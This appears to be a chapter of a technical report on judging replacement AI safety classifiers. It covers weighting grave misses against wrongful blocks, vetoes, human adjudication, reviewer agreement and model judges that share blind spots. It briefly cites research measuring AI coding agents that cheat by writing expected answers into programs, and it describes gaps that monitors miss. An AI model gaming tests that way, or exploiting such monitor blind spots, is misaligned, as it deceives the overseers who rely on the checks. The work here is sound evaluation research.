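The harm done by a wrong flag depends on how the developer responds to it. When Fable 5 wouldn't answer "What is protein?", the user got an answer from a weaker model and lost very little. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes another mild response, in which the company adjusts how the model handles a prompt. The consequences can be much more serious when a classifier looks for the sexual exploitation of children. Anthropic responds to this with warnings and account restrictions, and may ban users in severe or repeated cases. Its usage policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Mandatory CSAM Reporting to Authorities*, also commits the company to reporting abuse material to the authorities. A person reported by mistake could face a police investigation. If someone checks each case before the company acts, the developer should count only the mistakes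 that the check is likely to miss.

How grave an error is also depends on whether the user can tell it has happened. Understanding AI reports that Anthropic at first planned to degrade Fable 5's answers, without telling the user, when a prompt seemed aimed at building a rival frontier model. After an outcry, the company decided to hand such prompts to a weaker model and let the user see that it had done so. A user who doesn't know an answer has been degraded may rely on it, whereas a visible block lets them rephrase the question or go elsewhere.

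### Severity, confidence and frequency

Some monitors produce a single score that mixes how bad an action is with how sure the monitor is. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) has monitors rate the harmfulness of an assistant's action from 1 to 10, where 10 means the assistant is "clearly" carrying out a harmful or malicious command. A monitor could reasonably give a 5 to a petty but obvious offence, or to an action that might be either catastrophic or innocent. For models the researchers run themselves, the final score is the average of five ratings, and an unreadable reply counts as a 1. An average of 6.4 could come from five middling ratings or from three 10s and two 1s. In *From Constitutions to Control*, the judge returns separate scores for harm and confidence.

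The developer needs both numbers to choose a threshold. Suppose an item is harmful with probability *p*, a miss would cost L and a wrongful block B. Passing the item has an expected cost of p × L, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Blocking is cheaper when

p > B / (B + L)

If a miss is as bad as a wrongful block, the developer should block anything more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the developer should block anything with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. A developer who treated confidence as severity would block a probable insult but let through a possible bomb recipe, even though missing the recipe would be much worse.

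Reducing grades to pass or fail also discards information about how severe each failure is. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) grades responses from 1 to 5 and counts 3 or more as a safety failure, so a response that engages with a harmful request without precautions counts the same as one that carries it out in full. That is fine for measuring a failure rate, but a developer comparing two classifiers should keep the original grades.

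The weight given to an error should reflect its severity, since the count of errors already reflects how often it occurs. For example, few people ask about chemical weapons, so a classifier will make few errors on those requests. Giving these errors a low weight because they are rare would count their rarity twice.

### Expected cost

Once each grade has a severity weight, the developer can add up the cost of all the errors. Items on which the classifiers agree cost the same either way, so only the introduced and repaired errors affect the comparison:

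change in cost = Σ Lₛ × (introduced misses − repaired misses of grade s) + B × (introduced blocks − repaired blocks)

Lₛ is the weight of a miss of grade *s*, and B is the weight of a wrongful block. The challenger passes if the change is negative. Only the ratios between weights matter, since doubling every weight doubles the change but keeps its sign.

Suppose that in the running example, 4 of the 30 introduced misses are grave, 8 serious and 18 minor, while 1 of the 50 repaired misses is grave, 9 serious and 40 minor. The table shows the change in the weighted error total under two sets of weights. A wrongful block counts as 1 in both.

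| Error | Introduced | Repaired | Change at 100/10/1 | Change at 20/5/1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave miss | 4 | 1 | +300 | +60 |
| Serious miss | 8 | 9 | −10 | −5 |
| Minor miss | 18 | 40 | −22 | −22 |
| Wrongful block | 60 | 150 | −90 | −90 |
| Total | 90 | 200 | +178 | −57 |

With the first set of weights, the introduced errors total 558 and the repaired ones 380, so the challenger fails. With the second set, the introduced errors total 198 and the repaired ones 255, so it passes. The result depends on the weight given to a grave miss, and the challenger passes if one counts as fewer than about 40 minor misses. The weight given to a wrongful block could also change the result. If one of the 60 new wrongful blocks led to a false report to the police, and the developer counted that as 60 ordinary blocks, the challenger would fail even with the second set of weights.

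Heavy weights also make the total less certain. Its standard error is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared weights across the disagreements. With weights of 100/10/1, the standard error is about 228 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −270 to +625. With 20/5/1, the interval runs from about −159 to +45. Neither total is clear evidence for or against the challenger, although the unweighted counts strongly favour it. Nearly all of the uncertainty in the 100/10/1 total comes from the five grave items on which the classifiers disagree. To reduce it, the developer needs more grave test items, which must then count in proportion to how often such requests occur in real traffic.

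### The same errors in live traffic

The totals in the table apply to a test set in which one item in ten is harmful, a share the developer chose for convenience. Suppose again that one item in 1,000 is harmful in live traffic. A million items then include 1,000 harmful ones, the same number as in the test, so the challenger's extra missed harms still add 268 points at weights of 100/10/1. But the challenger now makes 9,990 fewer wrongful blocks rather than 90. If each wrongful block counts for 1 point, the challenger lowers the total by 9,722 points, although it failed on the test set with the same weights.

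The challenger has a higher weighted error total only if a wrongful block counts as less than 268/9,990, or about 0.027, of a minor missed harm. With weights of 20/5/1, the threshold is about 0.003. Few people have an opinion on weights this small, but the error counts are easier to judge. Per million items, the challenger misses three more grave harms and wrongly blocks 9,990 fewer harmless items, or about 3,300 fewer blocks for each extra grave miss. If a grave miss means working instructions for a nerve agent, and a block means an answer from a slightly weaker model, most people would probably keep the incumbent. If each block meant a suspended account, the choice would be harder.

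This calculation assumes that harmful requests in live traffic have the same mix of severities as those in the test set, but developers often include extra grave items in test sets on purpose. If grave requests were a tenth as common among harmful live requests as in the test set, the 300 points for grave misses would shrink to 30, and the challenger would also be ahead on missed harms, by 2 points. A developer therefore needs an estimate of how common each grade of severity is in live traffic, and should check whether the decision would change if that estimate were wrong by a factor of ten.

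### Blocking nearly all of biology

Anthropic, for example, gave grave misses a very large weight when it launched Fable 5. It blocked almost all biology queries at first, knowing that most of the people affected would have legitimate questions. Blocked users still got answers from Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic reports that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. In June the company told Axios that it was starting out more conservative and working to improve the safeguards over time (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

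The threshold formula shows why this could be reasonable. If a grave miss is as bad as 10,000 handoffs to Opus 5, blocking is better whenever the chance of grave harm is above about 0.01%. Anthropic calls the result a safety margin, a band of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very probably harmless.

In August the company narrowed this margin with the rewritten rules that cut handoffs by about 85% in its tests. Everyday health questions now mostly go through, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful research and dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends. But the company gives no figure for missed harms, so outsiders can't tell how much protection, if any, the update removed.

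Such a figure would also be hard to obtain. Suppose every avoided handoff was a wrongful block and one grave miss does as much harm as 100,000 wrongful blocks. The update would then reduce expected harm if it introduced fewer than one grave miss per 118,000 handoffs under the old classifier. To show this, by the rule of three, reviewers would have to check about 350,000 of those handoffs and find no new grave miss. A developer would therefore have to rely mainly on experts who examine the rules and on people who try to break the classifier.

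A fall in wrongful blocks can come partly from a change in what counts as harmful. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives from that model's cybersecurity safeguards, in part because users may now search for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Blocking such a search was correct under the old policy but would be wrongful under the new one. To compare the two classifiers fairly, the developer has to grade both under the policy that will be in force.

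### Google DeepMind's weighted error rates

Kramár and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, had nine error rates to balance when they set their probes' thresholds and compared designs. Kramár and colleagues combined these rates into a weighted average:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ × error rateᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Missed attacks were weighted at 5, wrongful flags on security questions that resemble attacks at 2, and wrongful flags on ordinary traffic at 50. The published totals match the result of averaging the rates within each group and then applying the weights.

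It looks as if the team considered a wrongly flagged coding question ten times as bad as a missed cyberattack. But these weights apply to rates, and harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks, so a one-point rise in the false-positive rate affects many more items than a one-point rise in the miss rate. To recover the cost of a single error, the weights have to be adjusted for prevalence:

cost of a miss / cost of a block = (weight on miss rate / weight on false-positive rate) × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence

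Kramár and colleagues don't give the share of prompts that are attacks. If it were one in 1,000, weights of 5 and 50 would mean that a missed attack counts about as much as 100 wrongful flags on ordinary prompts. At one in 100,000, it would count about as much as 10,000. The paper gives rarity as a reason for the weights, though it refers to rare "true negatives", apparently meaning attacks. Anyone who copies the weights for a service with a different share of attacks also changes how much each missed attack counts relative to a wrongful flag.

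The team first gave missed attacks a weight of 1. This produced fewer wrongful flags but far more misses, so they raised the weight to 5 and published both sets of results. At a weight of 1, the design they later selected wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts, compared with 0.7% at a weight of 5. However, it missed 17% of short attacks, compared with 8.6%, and 70% of attacks rewritten as stories, compared with 42%.

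The weights also changed which classifier came out ahead. Three of the classifiers were language models, which have no threshold to adjust, so their error rates stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did worst of the three under both sets of weights, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed places:

| | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of attacks missed | 11.5% | 19.0% |
| Average share of attack-like security questions wrongly flagged | 16.9% | 9.9% |
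| Average share of ordinary prompts wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Weighted error with a weight of 5 on misses | 2.04% | 2.21% |
| Weighted error with a weight of 1 on misses | 1.32% | 0.94% |

The two models would tie at a weight of about 3.7. Researchers can reasonably change a weight after seeing that it gives unacceptable thresholds, especially if they disclose the change. But if a promotion rule let a developer change the weight after the test, the developer could choose which model wins.

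Like accuracy and F1, a weighted average can hide very poor performance on one kind of input. With a weight of 1 on misses, a standard attention probe, which bases its output on the tokens it has learned to treat as important, had a weighted average of 0.94%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the probe missed 92% of attacks placed in very long prompts, while Gemini missed 13%.

### Net reclassification improvement

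Medical researchers have a similar measure for comparing models that predict the risk of a disease. Doctors often choose a treatment by risk category, so a new model changes a patient's care only if it moves the patient to another category. The net reclassification improvement, or NRI, adds up the moves in the right direction and subtracts the moves in the wrong one. It does this separately for people who go on to develop the disease and people who don't, then adds the two results:

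NRI = (share of cases moved up − share moved down) + (share of non-cases moved down − share moved up)

For a safety classifier, the harmful items are the cases, and moving up means the challenger flags an item the incumbent passed. In the running example, the harmful items contribute (50 − 30)/1,000, or 0.02, and the harmless ones contribute (150 − 60)/9,000, or 0.01, so the NRI is 0.03. With only two verdicts, the NRI equals the gain in recall plus the fall in the false-positive rate.

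Statisticians have criticised the measure on several grounds. It adds fractions of two different groups, so 0.03 doesn't mean that 3% of items got a better verdict. The net figure here is 110 items in 10,000, or 1.1%. It also gives both rates the same weight whatever the prevalence, so the prevalence determines how many wrongful blocks count as much as one missed harm, without anyone choosing that number. It is 999 if one item in 1,000 is harmful, and nine if one in ten is.

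A version without categories is worse, because it counts any change in the predicted risk, however small, as a move. If a new classifier raised every harmful item's score by 0.001 and lowered every harmless item's score by 0.001, it would get an NRI of 2, the highest possible, although hardly any verdicts would change. Badly calibrated models can also get a positive NRI without predicting any better.

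The weighted NRI deals with the problem of prevalence by putting a value on each correct move. With two verdicts, it is

weighted NRI = S × prevalence × gain in recall + B × (1 − prevalence) × fall in false-positive rate

S is the saving from catching a harmful item, and B is the saving from passing a harmless one. The weighted NRI equals the fall in expected cost if every missed harm is equally bad, which isn't the case in the running example. With S at 100, B at 1 and one item in 1,000 harmful, the weighted NRI corresponds to a saving of 11,990 points per million items, of which 2,000 come from missing 20 fewer harms. With the graded weights, the challenger's misses total 268 points more than the incumbent's, because its new misses are graver. A developer who uses the weighted NRI therefore needs a separate saving for each grade.

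The version with several categories could be useful when a classifier can trigger more than one kind of action. An item might move from "pass" to "send to a weaker model" or to "suspend the account". The ordinary NRI counts these moves equally, but a weighted version can penalise the second much more heavily if the item was harmless.

### Separate results for each grade

A developer can avoid choosing weights, at least at first, by reporting results for each grade of harm. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this for a monitor that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After Claude responds, the system adds a short instruction asking it to report whether the conversation involves potential harm, what kind, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should look at it. On Fable 5, self-assessment found 78% of the conversations that a stronger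 classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

The gap between 78% and 94% is reassuring because the monitor misses less urgent cases more often. If a fifth of the flagged conversations were high-priority, it would have found about 74% of the rest. But the comparison treats the stronger classifier's flags as the truth, so that classifier's mistakes count as correct answers and any harm that both systems miss goes uncounted. Priority may also differ from severity, since a reviewer might sensibly read a conversation with a likely moderate harm before one with a very unlikely grave harm.

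Suppose a rival monitor found 85% of the flagged conversations at every priority. Among 1,000 flagged conversations, 200 of them high-priority, it would miss 30 high-priority cases and 120 lower-priority ones, while self-assessment would miss 12 and 208. The rival would look better overall, but self-assessment is the better choice if one high-priority miss is worse than about five lower-priority misses. With the two rates side by side, a developer can see this trade-off without first agreeing on a full set of weights.

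The acceptable false-positive rate depends on what happens after a flag. Anthropic's probe-based blocking system refuses only 0.05% of traffic, and a blocking system with a false-positive rate of 1% would annoy many people. Self-assessment doesn't block anything. Business Today reports that it passes conversations on for offline review, and that Anthropic may retain the flagged ones for investigation. A wrongful flag takes some reviewing time and reduces privacy somewhat, so the developer can tolerate far more wrongful flags than wrongful refusals.

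### Weighted sum or veto

A veto is a condition that the challenger must meet regardless of its other results, such as no increase in grave misses. The challenger in the running example would fail that condition because it misses three more grave harms than the incumbent. Under a weighted sum, fewer wrongful blocks could offset those extra misses.

The case for the weighted sum is that it counts everything that happens to users and requires the developer to state the trade-off openly. A veto on any new grave miss can protect people less. If a challenger introduces one grave miss and repairs 20, the veto would reject it and keep an incumbent that misses 19 more grave harms. A veto also discourages thorough testing, because the developer could make promotion easier by writing fewer grave test items. If retraining gives each grave item a 1% chance of becoming a new miss, a challenger would fail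 63% of the time on a test with 100 grave items and 95% of the time on a test with 300.

A veto based on the net change in grave misses avoids the first problem, because a classifier that repairs 20 grave misses and adds one counts as an improvement. The veto can also include a non-inferiority margin, so that one item missed by chance doesn't decide the outcome.

One argument for the veto is that the weights are very uncertain. Nobody can measure whether helping someone make a nerve agent is 100 times or a million times as bad as passing a rude joke, yet the result of the sum can depend on the answer. On a large service, small savings can also add up to more than any fixed weight given to a grave miss. The 9,990 avoided blocks would outweigh three grave misses at 100 points each even if each block counted for only a twentieth of a point. The sum also assumes that harm grows in proportion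 to the number of errors, which is doubtful when attackers can find one grave gap and use it repeatedly. Finally, most of the people who would suffer from a grave miss are not the users who would benefit from fewer blocks.

A veto is harder to manipulate than a weight, but it can still be manipulated. A developer who wanted to promote the challenger could lower the weight of a grave miss from 100 to 20 or, under a veto, regrade three of the four new grave misses as serious. Fixing the weights and the grades before the test prevents both.

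Kramár and colleagues tried something like a veto, with hard cut-offs for false-positive rates, but found the sudden jumps in the score too confusing. Such jumps are a drawback when adjusting a threshold, because a probe just over the limit looks as bad as one far over it. They matter less when deciding whether to promote a classifier, because that decision has to change from no to yes at some point.

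An early search for probe designs used a compromise. It ran on AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The search multiplied each error rate by a weight and scored the probe by the largest result alone, so an improvement elsewhere couldn't make up for the worst rate. The weights were 200 for wrongly flagging ordinary prompts, 40 for long prompts, 6.7 for harmless security questions, and 4 for missing attacks. A score below 1 means the four rates are below 0.5%, 2.5%, 15% and 25% respectively. People may find it easier to agree on limits like these than on how many wrongly blocked prompts are as bad as one missed attack. But each limit applies to the error rate across a whole group of prompts, so a developer would still need a separate limit for grave misses.

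It seems best to use a veto for the few harms that no number of avoided blocks could justify, and a weighted sum for the rest. In the running example, the veto would depend on five items, four that only the challenger misses and one that only the incumbent misses. If the classifiers were equally good at catching grave harms, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur 37.5% of the time. The developer could delay replacing the incumbent and test both classifiers on several hundred more grave requests. Reading the four new misses would take minutes, and if they all had the same cause, the developer could fix it and test the result as a new challenger.

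## What human reviewers decide

With weights of 100/10/1, the challenger failed because the errors it introduced totalled 558 points and the errors it repaired totalled 380. Five grave items account for 500 of the combined 938 points. A human reviewer had to decide that these five items were harmful and grade them as grave, and another reviewer might have decided differently. This human review, which settles the correct label and severity of disputed items, is called adjudication.

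### Four separate decisions

The people who review a replacement have to decide four things:

- what the policy means, for example whether a ban on instructions for making weapons covers a historian's account of how an army made nerve agents
- whether a particular item is harmful under that policy
- how grave it would be to miss that item
- whether to promote the challenger.

A developer should keep these decisions separate, preferably by giving them to different people. Suppose one expert makes all four and labels a newly missed request about nerve agents as harmless. The expert may mean that the policy allows the request, that the answer would give an attacker nothing usable, or that a single miss doesn't justify delaying a launch. The last reason has no bearing on whether the request is harmful, and if it changes the label, the next challenger will be tested against a wrong label.

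Whoever is responsible for the policy should first answer any policy questions in general terms. Reviewers should then apply each answer to every similar item, whichever classifier it favours. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives similar advice for medical tests. If an expert panel has to devise a way to diagnose a condition because no accepted one exists, the guidance recommends that the panel work independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a specimen.

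### Reading the disputed items

The classifiers in the running example disagree on 290 items. A sound review could go like this:

1. Someone who isn't reviewing mixes the 290 with a similar number of items on which the classifiers agree, then removes both verdicts and the old label from each.
2. Two reviewers read every item separately and answer "harmful", "harmless" or "the policy is unclear". They also grade the severity of anything they call harmful.
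3. A third reviewer, who hasn't seen those answers, reads the items on which the two differ. The majority label stands, and an item with no majority counts as unclear. If all three give different grades, the middle one stands.
4. The developer reports how often the original two reviewers agreed.

Hiding the verdicts is the most important part. Reviewers will make mistakes, but if they don't know which classifier flagged an item, the mistakes shouldn't favour either one. If reviewers mislabel a share *e* of the disputed items, regardless of which classifier was right, then on average

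measured gain = (1 − 2e) × true gain

because each mistake turns a repaired error into an introduced one or the reverse. An error rate of 15% would shrink a gain of 110 items to 77. That could cost a good challenger its promotion, but it wouldn't make a bad one look good on average. Reviewers who know the verdicts can do more damage. If they gave the challenger the benefit of the doubt on 30 items that it actually got wrong, they would add 60 to its net gain.

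Removing the old labels stops reviewers from simply confirming them. The agreed items keep reviewers from assuming that every item is a hard case, and the developer also needs some of them to estimate recall.

The rule for settling disagreements between reviewers can matter as much as their judgement. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, had two annotators label 200 responses from a language model that the team was training with an automated safety judge called Jev. Of these, 60 were responses that Jev had confidently passed and another classifier had flagged. When the annotators disagreed, one designated annotator's label stood, and under that rule eight of the 60 were harmful. The count would have been 20 if a harmful label from either annotator had been enough, and zero if both had been required. A developer should choose the rule before anyone starts labelling.

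Items marked "the policy is unclear" should stay in the results. The FDA warns that discarding ambiguous results from a medical test will probably bias the estimates of its performance. One option it suggests is to calculate performance twice, counting the ambiguous results once as positive and once as negative. A developer can do the same with ambiguous labels. Suppose reviewers can't tell whether the policy covers two of the four grave requests that only the challenger misses. If those two count as harmful, the challenger's total stays at 558 against 380 for the classifier in use, and the challenger fails. If they count as harmless, the totals become 358 and 382, and it passes. The developer should therefore settle the policy question before choosing a classifier.

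### Reviewing repaired errors as well as introduced ones

Both totals change because correcting a label turns one kind of error into another. The incumbent flagged the two requests and the challenger passed them. If the requests are harmless, the challenger was right, and they count as repaired wrongful blocks, worth 1 point each, instead of introduced misses, worth 100 points each.

A developer who stopped there would promote the challenger. But suppose reviewers also check the one grave miss that the challenger repaired and find that item harmless too. The challenger was wrong to flag it, so the repaired total falls by 100 points and the introduced total rises by 1.

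| Labels | Introduced errors | Repaired errors | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first given | 558 | 380 | Fails |
| Two grave introduced misses prove harmless | 358 | 382 | Passes |
| The grave repaired miss proves harmless as well | 359 | 282 | Fails |

Reviewing only the introduced errors, which are what people fear from a new classifier, favours the challenger, because correcting a label there can only help it. Suppose reviewers find nine wrong labels among the 90 introduced errors. The challenger's net gain rises from 110 items to 128. If they then found 12 wrong labels among the 200 repaired errors, it would fall to 104. Severity grades have the same problem, because a reviewer who rereads only the new misses can lower their grades but never finds a repaired miss that deserves a lower grade.

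The 170 items that both classifiers got wrong are also worth reviewing, because it is some evidence that a label is mistaken when both classifiers contradict it. This review can wait, though, because correcting those labels doesn't change the comparison between the classifiers.

### How far reviewers agree

Raw agreement between reviewers can look impressive when most items are harmless. Suppose two reviewers read 200 items and each labels 20 as harmful, but only ten items are on both lists. They agree on 180 items, or 90%, yet each of them passes half of what the other calls harmful. Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

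κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each gave as many harmful labels as before but assigned them at random. Here it is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Kappa is the agreement above chance, 0.08, divided by the most possible above chance, 0.18, which gives 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

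The two annotators in the study by Lee and colleagues worked from the same written guidelines. They agreed on 164 (85%) of the 193 responses that both felt able to judge, but kappa was only 0.21. The sample had unusually many borderline responses, so their agreement on ordinary traffic would probably have been higher. Items on which two classifiers disagree are likely to be borderline too, so a developer shouldn't expect reviewers to reach a high kappa on them.

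Kappa also changes with prevalence, so a kappa from the disputed items isn't comparable with one from a whole dataset. Prevalence can distort other measures of agreement too. In an FDA example, the share of results positive on an established test that are also positive on a new one falls from 91% to 77% when the condition becomes rarer, although neither test has changed. The FDA also discourages relying on kappa or any other overall measure alone, because overall agreement can be good even when agreement on positive or on negative results is very low. It recommends reporting the two separately. In the example of the two reviewers, agreement would be 50% for harmful labels and 94% for harmless ones. Reviewers who agree can also both be wrong, since they may share a misconception.

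Sometimes the test item is at fault. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) measured how often AI coding agents cheat, for instance by writing the expected answers into a program. In nine of its 154 problems, the official tests either rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. Those nine problems supplied only 18 of the 308 submissions used to check the model judges, but they accounted for four of GPT-5's five mistakes as a judge, and most of those mistakes were arguable. The paper reported results for the ambiguous problems separately, and a developer could likewise report a challenger's gain with and without the unclear items. If reviewers hardly agree on the grave items, a third opinion won't make the labels much more reliable, and the policy probably needs rewriting.

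### What the disagreements can't show

Reviewers can calculate the difference in accuracy from the disputed items alone, but not either classifier's recall, which also depends on the harms that both catch and the harms that both miss. In the example, both classifiers catch 870 harmful items and both miss another 50. If nobody had labelled the test set beforehand, reviewers who saw only the disagreements would not know either number.

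Medical researchers argued for years over discrepant analysis, which is supposed to get round this limit. Laboratories used it to evaluate DNA tests for infectious diseases. They ran each specimen through the new test and an established method, such as culture (trying to grow the microbe). When the two disagreed, a third test decided which was right, and the laboratory corrected the established method's results to match. It assumed that both methods were right wherever they agreed, and calculated the new test's recall from the corrected table.

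The FDA works through an example with 220 patients, 51 of whom have the condition:

| New test | Established test | Patients | With the condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The new test detects 44 of the 51 ill patients, a recall of 86.3%. Discrepant analysis examines only the nine patients on whom the tests disagree. It counts the 40 patients with two positive results as ill and the 171 with two negative results as healthy, which gives a recall of 45 out of 46, or 97.8%. This recall figure therefore omits the six ill patients whom both tests missed. The corrected table also shows the two tests agreeing on 99.5% of patients instead of 95.9%, and the FDA points out that settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise this figure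 too.

Defenders of discrepant analysis claimed that it caused little bias in specificity, the share of healthy people whom a test clears, and typically less than comparison with culture did. Hadgu disputed this in *Discrepant analysis* (2001), calling the method biased and unscientific. Hadgu's *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method* (2000) cites a hypothetical example by McAdam in which the method markedly inflated a test's apparent performance. Astles found in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* that the bias usually makes a test look better than it is. In its guidance, the FDA says it knows of no valid way to estimate recall by resolving only the disagreements, and it tells manufacturers not to present the corrected table.

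The defenders' point about specificity holds up fairly well in the FDA's own example, where the method gives 100% and the true figure is 99.4%. It holds up less well for safety classifiers. In the running example, discrepant analysis would put the challenger's specificity at 99.3% instead of 98.0%. That means a false-positive rate of 0.7% instead of 2%, so the method would hide two-thirds of the wrongful blocks. It would also put recall at 97.2% instead of 92%. On a million live items with one in 1,000 harmful, it would put recall at 99.8%, because it would count 13,320 harmless items that both classifiers block as correctly caught harms.

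The FDA also states that resolving the disagreements can show which test is right more often, but not by how much. This seems to contradict the accuracy identity. In the FDA's example, the new test was right about eight of the nine disputed patients and the old test about one, so the new test's accuracy is higher by exactly 7/220, or about 3.2 percentage points. But the nine patients alone can't show the relative improvement. Among them, errors fell from eight to one, but both tests were also wrong about seven other patients, so total errors fell from 15 to eight. Applying the 3.2-point difference to a group where the condition is rarer would also require knowing how the tests perform on ill and healthy patients separately.

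To estimate recall, reviewers also have to check a random sample of the items on which the classifiers agree. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* credits this design to Meier (1998) and shows how to calculate the estimates and their confidence intervals. In the running example, suppose reviewers read the 290 disputed items, the 990 that both classifiers flag, and a random tenth of the 8,720 that both pass. They could expect that tenth to contain about five of the 50 harms that both classifiers missed, and would multiply by ten to estimate the total. The estimate is rough, because finding five is compatible with a true total of about 16 to 117, which would put the challenger's recall between 86% and 95%.

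Another honest option is to investigate the disagreements but leave the original figures unchanged. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* does this for a test that detects microbes in joint fluid. A developer can also report a limit instead of an estimate. Gabor and colleagues couldn't read every submission, so people reviewed mainly the ones that an automated check had flagged, and the team presents its rate of cheating as a lower bound.

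### Model judges as reviewers

Reading hundreds of items twice is slow, so a developer may prefer to have a language model do it. Sandoval and Topcu had GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, apply a written policy to about 28,000 exchanges from two public datasets. Its labels matched the human ones on 91.9% of exchanges in one dataset (kappa 0.84) and 93.0% in the other (kappa 0.77). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower in the second dataset because chance agreement there was about 70%, compared with about 50% in the first.

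These are good figures, but the judge still disagrees with human labels on 7% to 8% of items. The classifiers in the running example disagree with each other on only 2.9%. The items they disagree on are presumably among the hardest, and if the judge's mistakes fell mainly on them, it could decide most of them wrongly.

A judge's labels can also favour changes that people would reject. Sandoval and Topcu used the judge's labels to train an add-on that overturns some of a classifier's verdicts, and they tested it on three classifiers with each dataset. Accuracy rose in all six combinations when measured against the judge's labels, but fell in two when measured against human labels. In the worse of those two, the accuracy of a classifier called WildGuard rose 1.3 points by the judge's labels and fell 2.9 points by the human labels. WildGuard had been trained on part of that dataset, so it already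 matched the human labels 98.7% of the time. Training on labels from a judge that matched them only 93% of the time was unlikely to improve on that. A developer shouldn't use the same judge to label a challenger's training data and to decide whether the challenger is better.

Using a different judge may not help much, because models tend to miss the same things. Jev, the judge that Lee and colleagues studied, returns the probability that a response is harmful, so users can accept its confident verdicts and send the rest to a stronger judge. On a public test set, it confidently passed 30 of the 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, and never confidently flagged a harmless one. When Lee and colleagues set two open classifiers to send on the same share of uncertain cases, Llama-Guard-3 confidently passed 29 harmful responses and WildGuard passed 33. Of Jev's 30 misses, Llama-Guard-3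 shared 15 and WildGuard shared 16. If the errors had been independent, Llama-Guard-3 would have shared about three.

Stronger models did little better than Jev on the responses from the training runs. Jev had confidently passed ten responses whose final human label was "harmful". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both caught only one of these, and it was the same one. Ten is a small sample, and at most one of the two annotators called each response harmful, so the models may have been right about some of them.

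Blind spots that a judge shares with the incumbent are a particular problem when it compares the incumbent with a challenger. Suppose the challenger catches 50 harmful items that the incumbent misses, but misses 30 that the incumbent catches, so it misses 20 fewer overall. If the judge labelled half of those 50 items harmless and every other disputed item correctly, it would count 25 repaired misses as new wrongful blocks. The challenger would then appear to introduce 30 missed harms and repair only 25.

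Updating the judge didn't remove the blind spot in Jev's case, and the next version confidently passed 29 of the harmful responses. The two versions gave different verdicts on 0.7% to 1.8% of items, depending on the dataset, which is about as large as the 1.1-point gain in the running example. A developer who scored the incumbent with an old judge and the challenger with a new one could therefore mistake the change of judge for a change of classifier. Rescoring the incumbent with the new judge avoids this and is cheap. Lee and colleagues paid 14 cents to run all 4,324 of their items through the new version.

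Model judges are more useful for choosing what people should read. Among the audited responses that Jev was unsure about, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of the nine harmful ones but also flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones. That is too many mistakes for a final verdict but acceptable if a person checks each flag. People should still read every disputed item that might be serious. They should also read a random sample of the items that every model passes, because models with the same blind spot will all miss the same harmful items.

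### Whether reviewers may overrule the result

Once reviewers have settled the labels and grades, someone has to sign off on the replacement. The developer must decide in advance whether that person may override the promotion rule's result.

The argument against allowing this is that people can find reasons for a launch they already want. The people who know a challenger best have often built it, and they can explain away a grave miss without being dishonest. They might argue that the wording was artificial, or that the main model would have refused the request anyway, and they might be right. But they have no motive to look for similar reasons to discount the errors the challenger fixed. Discretion can also undo the protection a statistical test provides. Suppose a rule promotes 5% of unacceptable challengers, and the person signing off overturns one in five rejections without being able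 to tell good challengers from bad. The share of unacceptable challengers promoted then rises to 24%.

The gravest errors are often too few to support a statistical conclusion. If the challenger introduces four grave misses and repairs one, that is weak evidence that it is worse, and a decision based on this difference would rest largely on chance. Reviewers can learn more by reading the missed requests. If all four used the same simple disguise, an attacker could reuse it, and the challenger is more dangerous than the count alone indicates. If they have nothing in common, they may be borderline requests, some of which change result with any retraining.

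A fixed pass mark can be just as arbitrary on a small sample. In one of Sandoval and Topcu's experiments, an update failed its acceptance test because it caught 35 of 47 harmful items when it needed 36. The same update passed on a larger set with 573 harmful items. A sensible reviewer would have asked for more data after the first result.

It is much safer for reviewers to ask for more data than to promote a challenger that has failed. If they delay a good challenger by mistake, the incumbent stays in service a little longer, whereas a mistaken promotion exposes users to errors that the rule had detected. But delay can also do harm. In the replays of network traffic, a cautious gate kept a failing incumbent in place. A decision to wait should therefore come with a date and a list of the evidence that would end it.

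For promotions against the rule, a developer could require several safeguards:

- Nobody who built the challenger may sign off the override.
- The person who does must write down the reasons beforehand, including what later evidence would show that the decision was wrong.
- A reason for discounting one error applies to every similar item, including the errors that the challenger repaired.
- The developer limits how often anyone may override the rule, and later checks how the classifiers promoted this way performed.

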